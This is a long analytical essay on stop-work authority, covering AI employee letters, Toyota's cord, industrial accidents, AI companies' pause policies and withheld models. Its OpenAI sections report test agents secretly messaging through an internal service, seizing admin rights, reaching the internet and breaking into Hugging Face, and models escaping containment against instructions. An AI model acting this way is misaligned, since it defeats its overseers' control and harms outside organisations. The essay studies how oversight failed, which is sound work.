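These shares are rough estimates. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. That page also listed employers beside signers' comments, so the search may have counted some people twice. The staff totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4 percent of the most prominent employees signed.

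More than 95 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, compared with 3.3 percent for the 2026 letter. The 2023 letter concerned their own jobs and chief executive, and Trask counted the 2026 signatures on the first day, when some employees may not have heard of the letter. The difference therefore does not show that hardly anyone at OpenAI worried about the speed of AI.

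OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that at some point AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement," and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the letter and that its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the same need. The companies' support made signing safer than most safety interventions, because employees were publicly agreeing with their employers. This also makes the signatures weaker evidence of courage or strong conviction, especially at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several founders had signed.

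### The silence on extinction

The signers of the 2026 letter warned of systems beyond human control but did not mention that such systems might kill everyone. Industry leaders had acknowledged that risk in May 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The 2026 letter is more definite about the action to take than the 2023 statement, which did not commit its signers to any in particular.

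In a clause-by-clause commentary that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, objected to the letter's vagueness. He called the letter progress but said it was "softpedaling." He said experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by promising better commutes.

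Soares objected most specifically to the phrase "address emerging risks." The public may take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while some signers mean AI systems that copy themselves, build their own factories and replace humanity. He also thought that "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. He would have preferred to say that society may need the "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

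Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and liked Soares's sentence better than the original, but he defended the drafters' choice. The phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose," he wrote, and using the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signers. People who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree to prepare for it. He also read the mention of security measures as a claim that they are necessary, which leaves advocates free to argue later that they are not enough.

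Mowshowitz is probably right that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded text, since viemccoy and others said openly that they opposed stopping, but how many fewer is a guess. The drafters could have found out by showing half of a sample of employees the published text and the other half Soares's version. Most people would think Soares's clearer warning worth losing a tenth of the signers, but few would think it worth losing Amodei and both companies' endorsements.

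### Breadth and content

When a request is worded so that more people can sign it, readers learn less about what the signers agree on. Suppose that at a company of 1,000 people, 300 would sign a request for tools to slow AI, 120 of those would also sign a request to slow it now, and 30 of those 120 would also sign a request to stop it. A letter requesting only the tools would get 300 signatures. Readers could not tell from it whether 30 of the signers want to stop AI or all 300 do, so the company's managers and its most worried researchers could each claim all 300 as supporters.

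Signers of the real letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, expressed widely different views in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Signers also differed about who should act first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved, while Ball suggested beginning with the United States and China. The letter had 76 comments when it had 1,171 signatures, so at most about 6 percent of signers had explained their views there.

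The drafters could have kept the broad text and asked each signer to tick any stronger statements they also supported. This would have deterred few signers, provided the stronger statements were optional, and would have shown how many people supported each one. It might also have embarrassed the organizers if only a handful had ticked the strongest statement.

Ambiguity is most useful when the goal is to show that a concern is widespread. Schulman said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." In the threshold model, an employee who knows that a thousand colleagues share a worry may be more willing to voice it. But when someone has to decide whether to stop a particular training run, the request needs to name that action, because a vague phrase lets the decision-maker choose its meaning. Similarly, a first officer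 who wants the captain to turn needs to specify the turn.

### What the letter led to

The quickest results were the two companies' endorsements and a change in observers' beliefs about AI employees. Mowshowitz said the letter raised his hopes partly because so many people were willing to sign it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024, also became more optimistic about how companies and governments would handle AI.

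Neither endorsement committed a company to slow down under any stated condition. The signers' request to the government specified no agency, budget or deadline, so officials could claim to have met it by funding a study. One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the request would work, because employees have power over their managers, as they did in 2023, but little over American foreign policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise and that public signals from credible people help them justify acting.

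Altman was using the new vocabulary at about the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. The letter may not have influenced him, since the term came from inside his own company. He also said that OpenAI had paused model training that month because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

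## Authority to stop work, and pauses that were refused

Someone who asks for a halt needs another person to agree, however well they word the request. Stop authority removes the need for that agreement. The organization decides in advance who may stop which work and on what grounds, and people can object to the rule then, while no deadline is pressing. When a danger appears, the person nearest to it stops the work, and colleagues debate afterward whether that was necessary.

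### Toyota's cord

The best-known example of authority to stop work is the cord that Toyota hung along its assembly lines. Some of its plants have since replaced the cord with buttons. Jeffrey Liker describes the system in *The Toyota Way* (2004).

1. A worker who notices a defect, a missing part or a hazard, or who is falling behind, pulls the cord.
2. A yellow light shows the worker's station on an overhead board called an andon, and a tune plays. The line keeps moving.
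3. The team leader comes over. The two of them have until the car reaches the end of the station, usually well under a minute, to deal with the problem.
4. If they solve it, the leader pulls the cord again to cancel the call.
5. If they don't, the light turns red and that section of the line stops by itself when the car reaches the end of the station.

Toyota keeps a buffer of seven to ten cars between sections, so the rest of the factory can keep running for several minutes while one section is stopped.

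A worker who pulls the cord on a Toyota assembly line does not have to prove there is a problem. The line stops unless the team leader cancels the pull in time, so it also stops when the leader is unsure. Leaders cancel most pulls. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that only about one pull in twelve stopped the line.

Toyota also treats pulling the cord as part of the job. John Shook, a former Toyota manager, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that when the company opened a joint factory with General Motors in California, GM managers doubted whether workers should have the right to stop the line. Toyota's managers answered that stopping it would be an obligation. The obligation means workers don't have to defend stopping the line as a personal choice, which colleagues might question if it were only a right.

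A cord for stopping the line achieves little by itself. In 2007 Steve Schifferes of BBC News reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it about twice a week. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The factories differed in other ways too, but Ford's line is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's.

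The cord system suits faults that one worker can see at one station, but it gives no equivalent way to raise the alarm to a worker who thinks the whole factory is making too many mistakes.

### Stop-work authority in hazardous industries

Oil, chemical, construction and power companies commonly tell every employee and contractor that they may stop any job they consider unsafe. Workers use this right much less often than they see reason to. In a 2010 survey of more than 2,600 employees by Phillip Ragain and colleagues, who are safety consultants, respondents said they stepped in about 39 percent of the time when they saw something unsafe. Common reasons for not stepping in were that the other person would get defensive or angry and that speaking up would make no difference. Respondents probably remembered their own conduct too favorably, and the consultants sell training in how to intervene.

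Another reason workers may not stop work appears in the title of a 2018 study by David Weber and colleagues, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."* Jop Havinga and colleagues question whether workers see the choice that way. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), they argue that people who run into a hazard mostly look for a different way to do the job. If so, a company that counts formal stops will miss many of the occasions when its staff avoided a danger, as well as those when they improvised and avoided harm only by luck.

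Employees at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, all had the authority to stop work, but none used it before a fire there on August 6, 2012. Workers found a leak that day in a pipe that carried hot oil. They kept the unit running for more than two hours while a crew stripped off insulation to find the hole. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some employees had been uneasy about carrying on but had left the decision to managers. Because everyone at the scene could have stopped the work, each of them could assume that someone better informed had decided not to.

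Stopping a refinery unit is also a much bigger step than pulling a cord. It can mean days of lost production, and the shutdown itself is hazardous. Chevron's employees had no small first step they could take to summon help and set a time limit.

California rewrote its refinery rules after the fire. Since 2017, refineries have had to let any employee refuse a dangerous task or recommend a shutdown. They must also let the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, which means the operator cannot assume that the decision belongs to someone else.

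### A request to stop the 737 line

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and a retired Navy squadron commander, had no stop-work rule to rely on. In 2018 Boeing was raising production of the 737 from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Parts were arriving late, mechanics were finishing jobs out of planned order, and employees were working long stretches of overtime.

On June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, and recommended shutting down the production line so that the factory could catch up. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. They met on July 18. Pierson later told Congress that he had told Campbell he had seen the military halt operations over lesser safety problems, and that Campbell had replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Production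 continued, and Pierson retired that August.

Pierson's account is the main evidence for what Campbell said. If it is accurate, Campbell's answer rejected Pierson's comparison of the factory to an organization that puts safety before output. Campbell did not dispute any of Pierson's figures in that answer, so better data on overtime would not have met his objection.

Two new 737 MAX aircraft from Renton soon crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes mostly to a flight-control system called MCAS, rather than to what Pierson had warned about. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that was giving false readings. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to business pressure. They write that Boeing suppressed many safety activities around MCAS and argued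 to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737's version differed in ways that pilots were never told about.

That pressure affected design and certification, whereas Pierson was worried about assembly. Whether poor assembly also played a part is less settled. Indonesia's investigators found that the faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight was a secondhand replacement that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated, not a part that came from Renton. Pierson has asked why such a new aircraft needed a replacement. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false readings on the second aircraft on electrical defects from production. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and said the evidence indicated that something had hit the sensor, most likely a bird.

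Later findings about the factory lend more support to Pierson's complaint. A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX concluded in 2020 that production pressure had jeopardized safety at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Workers at Renton had opened the panel to allow a repair, kept no record of doing so, and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it. The Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. An audit by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after the blowout found many failures to follow manufacturing procedures, and the agency capped production at 38 aircraft a month. The blowout and the audit concern work done about five years after Pierson's email. They make his description of a factory under strain more believable, but don't show that a pause in 2018 would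 have prevented either crash.

Boeing did stop the 737 MAX production line in January 2020. By then regulators had grounded the plane for ten months, about 400 undelivered aircraft had piled up, and it was expensive to continue production as well as to stop it.

Pierson might have done better with a limit that Boeing had adopted in advance. Suppose the company had agreed to freeze the production rate whenever mechanics were doing more than a certain share of jobs out of order. Pierson could then have reported that the share was above the limit, and Campbell would have had to explain why the limit should not apply.

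### Explaining an unwelcome decision

Even someone with full authority to stop work has to deal with the people whose work has stopped. Research on fair process suggests that they will accept a bad result more readily if they see the decision-making as consistent, explained and open to their views. In a 1996 review of 45 samples, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found that fair process mattered most when people disliked the result.

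*To Justify or Excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples by John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt, examined how explanations affect judgments of fairness and behavior such as cooperating, retaliating or withdrawing. Explanations helped more after unfavorable decisions than after favorable ones. Excuses, in which decision-makers say they had no real alternative, helped more than justifications, in which they accept responsibility and argue that the decision was right.

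The paper's explanation is that people harmed by a decision ask whether the decision-maker could have acted differently, and whether they should have. If a believable excuse persuades them that there was no choice, they have little reason to ask the second question. A decision-maker who offers a justification admits that there was a choice, which invites an argument about values.

This gives rules set in advance a second advantage, though Shaw, Wild and Colquitt did not study safety halts. A manager who stops a project because a test result crossed an agreed limit can honestly say that the rule required it, while one who acts on personal judgement can offer only a justification, which colleagues who value speed may reject.

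An experiment by Jerald Greenberg (1990) suggests how much a good explanation can achieve. A manufacturer that had lost contracts cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, the president spent about 90 minutes showing workers the figures, expressing regret and answering questions. At the other, an executive announced the cut in about 15 minutes and explained little. Theft, which Greenberg estimated from missing stock, rose from about 3 percent to nearly 6 percent at the first plant and nearly 9 percent at the second. About 23 percent of workers resigned at the second plant and fewer than 5 percent at the first. Because each condition had only one plant, local differences could explain part of the gap.

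Explanations can also do harm. In *When Social Accounts Backfire* (2004), Daniel Skarlicki, Robert Folger and Julie Gee found that a polite message or an apology could make people react worse to an unfair result, presumably because it looked like manipulation. An untrue excuse is risky because staff who learn that the manager had a choice after all have a second grievance and will doubt the next excuse.

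### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies began to write stopping rules for themselves in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level needed. If its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were. Anthropic said this would give it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since it would have to solve them to continue training.

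Such a promise resembles Toyota's cord in that researchers who found a dangerous ability in a model would not have to persuade anyone that danger justified a halt, because the company had already agreed that it did. But Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results, and could change the policy with its board's approval.

Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. The October 2024 version kept a pause as a last resort but allowed interim safeguards. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would admit publicly that the overall risk was high. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. As the policy provided, it switched on the stricter safeguards and released the model without having to pause.

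Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to TIME, it would consider delaying development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

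Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the protections it had set for the most dangerous models, particularly against theft by hostile states, were probably more than any single company could achieve. And if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models.

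Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company already had rivals. People who relied on the original promise could fairly expect it to hold under the same conditions that Anthropic later gave as grounds for dropping it. The uncertainty of the tests is a newer discovery. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a line, a company could presume that it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or stop treating the line as a reason to halt.

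The difference mattered in practice in August 2026, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced a pause four days later. In July, Mowshowitz had suggested requiring any company that could not pass mandatory safety tests to stop training its most advanced models until it could. A company would not be able to rewrite that requirement as it can its own rule.

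### An alert that did not stop the test

Before OpenAI halted anything in response to the Hugging Face break-in, its staff had at least one good opportunity to stop the test that led to it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym in June to test whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they had started using it to leave messages for one another.

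On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

On July 4 the agents' activity overwhelmed Artifactory and it went down. While restoring it, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. The responders took the compromised copy offline, built a new one and blocked the known weaknesses. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

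The staff who let the test continue in June had correctly diagnosed what was happening. They may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test would inevitably do some hacking, which would make an alarming observation look expected. The report does not say that anyone forbade them to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to early signals, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

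Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added that the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model meant to do. It did not use them on this test because it had underestimated the model, Yang reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI continues to pause frontier model training"), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### What OpenAI halted

"OpenAI paused training" became a common summary of that summer, but the company stopped several different things for different lengths of time.

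| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Staff access to an internal model built for very long tasks | Limited access returned with new monitoring |
| July 20 | ExploitGym, across the company | Still disabled when the incident report came out |
| July 20 onward | Use of advanced models in research that could run code or reach the internet | Resumed project by project under stricter controls |
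| July 25 | All training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, and of models derived from it | OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage |
| By August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| By August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |

In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the last two halts and adds that many projects involving Astra, the company's next major model, were also waiting for more secure facilities. Work on products and other research continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development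 over safety.

The spring pause had applied to the use of a finished model. In one case the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to a staff messaging channel. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as evidence that the company could notice trouble, pause and recover. OpenAI published the paper on July 20, the day it realized that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

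### Who decided, and what reasons they gave

Responders shut down the test and cleaned up the compromised systems in the first hours of July 20. Who ordered the larger halts is less clear. The August post attributes them to "we," and Altman defended them in public. OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders and that a board committee oversees safety, but these standing roles don't establish who ordered the halts. OpenAI's remaining tasks include clarifying who has the right to pause or end work when a model misbehaves, so the rules were probably unclear during the crisis.

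OpenAI's explanations combined an excuse with a justification. The excuse was its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets danger thresholds for models. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and Forlini notes that the framework committed it to pausing development at that point. Altman gave the justification in an interview with TIME, quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026): "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum."

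The role of the break-in was less clear. In July Altman had cited it as the reason for a pause in training. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," and Altman said that no single event had been decisive. He pointed to a series of research findings that unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Both accounts can be true, because the July shutdowns dealt with one research model and the August measures covered future ones. But an employee who heard only the headlines could reasonably have wondered which danger the company was responding to.

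The halts were more than a gesture, since OpenAI accepted delays while preparing to sell shares to the public and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. Critics doubted the company's understanding of the problem more than its sincerity. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, credited OpenAI with taking expensive precautions but argued that it still did not know what needed fixing.

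### How staff were told

The public and OpenAI's staff learned much of what the company said about the halts at the same time, through blog posts, a press briefing and Altman's posts on X. Before the main announcement, members of its technical staff had told a security conference in Las Vegas that the company was slowing testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The August post does not explain how managers told the researchers whose projects had stopped, or whether those researchers could object.

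At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of agreeing on a voluntary pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The halts were not followed by a revolt like the one in November 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman was guessing, but it is reasonable to suspect that many researchers thought the halts were overdue. The researchers also kept their jobs and could turn to other work, and OpenAI moved safety projects into the new secure facilities first.

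### Thirty minutes of doubt

OpenAI's new rule that most resembles stop authority applies when its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have had to show that the test was safe to continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged them more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule also lets staff tell an annoyed colleague that they are following an instruction. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers had no rule requiring a delay if doubts remained unresolved after half an hour.

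At Toyota, a call stops the line unless someone cancels it, whereas work at OpenAI continues unless someone pauses it. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically if the people paged about it did not respond.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its repairs, a broader halt than any in the summer.

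## Refusing to release an AI model

OpenAI's halts in 2026 interrupted unfinished work. When a company instead calls a finished model too dangerous to release, it also tells everyone how powerful the model is, so outsiders can take the announcement as a warning or suspect that it is an advertisement.

OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In 2023 some of Google's reviewers tried to hold back the chatbot Bard, but the company released it.

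### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in a post titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It published a research paper and a version less than a tenth the size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Ilya Sutskever helped write the post, as did Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic.

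OpenAI's main evidence was samples of the model's writing. The most famous was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI said had taken ten tries. The samples showed that GPT-2 could write fluently, but not that anyone would do much harm with fluent text. Most outside researchers could not examine the full model to judge for themselves.

Many of those researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues." Others welcomed the decision as practice for later models that might be more dangerous. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

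OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5. By then, withholding the full model was preventing little, because two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own model of the same size in August. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI reviewed the episode in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019). Cornell University researchers had found that people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, and that of the version released in August 6.72. Middlebury Institute researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and had built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text.

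The lack of misuse could mean either that the alarm was false or that the delay gave people time to prepare. But the credibility scores suggest that the last stage of the delay achieved little, since the version already public was nearly as convincing as the one still withheld.

### Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. After people noticed, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

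Google asked its staff to test Bard before releasing it to the public. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, reported that one employee called Bard a "pathological liar." Another said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal note that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

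In March, two employees whose job was to review Google's AI products tried to stop the launch, according to *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) in the New York Times. They recommended against launching in a risk assessment. Grant and Weise's sources said that Jen Gennai, who directed the group responsible for such reviews, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

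Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers. Her account and the one she disputed are more compatible than they seem, since a manager could add risks, lower the severity of others and delete the conclusion in one edit.

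Gennai also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch it. By this reasoning, they could describe dangers but had no right to say what Google should do about them. Calling Bard an experiment was also a good answer to the complaint that it was not ready, because people expect experiments to go wrong sometimes.

Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21. In May it dropped the waiting list and expanded to 180 countries. Some staff complained to reporters, but the company faced no revolt. Outside tests supported the reviewers' doubts about accuracy. In April the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that it had tested Bard on 100 false narratives and that Bard had written text promoting 78 of them. Any manager at Google could have checked the reviewers'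 complaint by asking Bard a few questions, but the reviewers still lost the dispute.

### What Anthropic showed about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to attack a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in the Anthropic post *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about its ability to combine separate weaknesses into complete attacks.

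Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of what the model found:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it
- several flaws in Linux that an attacker could combine to take full control of a computer.

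The maintainers of these programs had already fixed the flaws, so outsiders could look them up. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more, most of which it could not describe without helping attackers. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text since April. This prevents the company from inventing its evidence afterward, though it does not show that a flaw is serious.

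The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was a step up from earlier models and significantly better at simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

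Anthropic gave defenders access to the model instead of keeping it to itself. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and so could more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

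Two months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause dangerous work, and it announced the restriction as a judgement, not as the result of a rule. Staff who worked on the findings supported them publicly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical case and names 26 authors.

### The charge of marketing

Outside experts disagreed about the decision from the start. Willison (2026) supported it the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit commenters were comparing Mythos to GPT-2.

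The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, made the same comparison and pointed out that Dario Amodei and other Anthropic leaders had co-written the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of repeating one routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." The Mythos announcement did bring publicity. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes a New York Times column in which Thomas Friedman set aside the war with Iran to write about a "stunning advance" in AI.

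Marcus's sequence fits what happened, but it would also fit a company that found a real danger, warned people about it, and released the model once it had safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the claim about danger by separating two abilities that people in the debate had conflated. On an index combining about fifteen tests of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which skeptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion came from tests that compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos.

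The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found as many with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those tools. The evidence therefore gives Schneier's objection some support when it comes to finding flaws, but much less when it comes to exploiting them.

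Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised a different suspicion, that Anthropic was using talk of danger to hide a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's later conduct gives this some support. When it released a public version in June, it planned to withdraw the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. A company can be short of computing power and also worried about hackers, and restricting access helps with both.

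### How the restriction changed

On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations to the program. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and said the model's safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no safeguards sufficient. Approved defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

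Between June 2 and June 9, Anthropic most likely settled for less precise safeguards. The June 2 post described the problem as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were deliberately crude. Separate programs detected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, including many harmless ones, and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards on nearly any request. They had found none, although the AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

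Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given no details in writing and had described only a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

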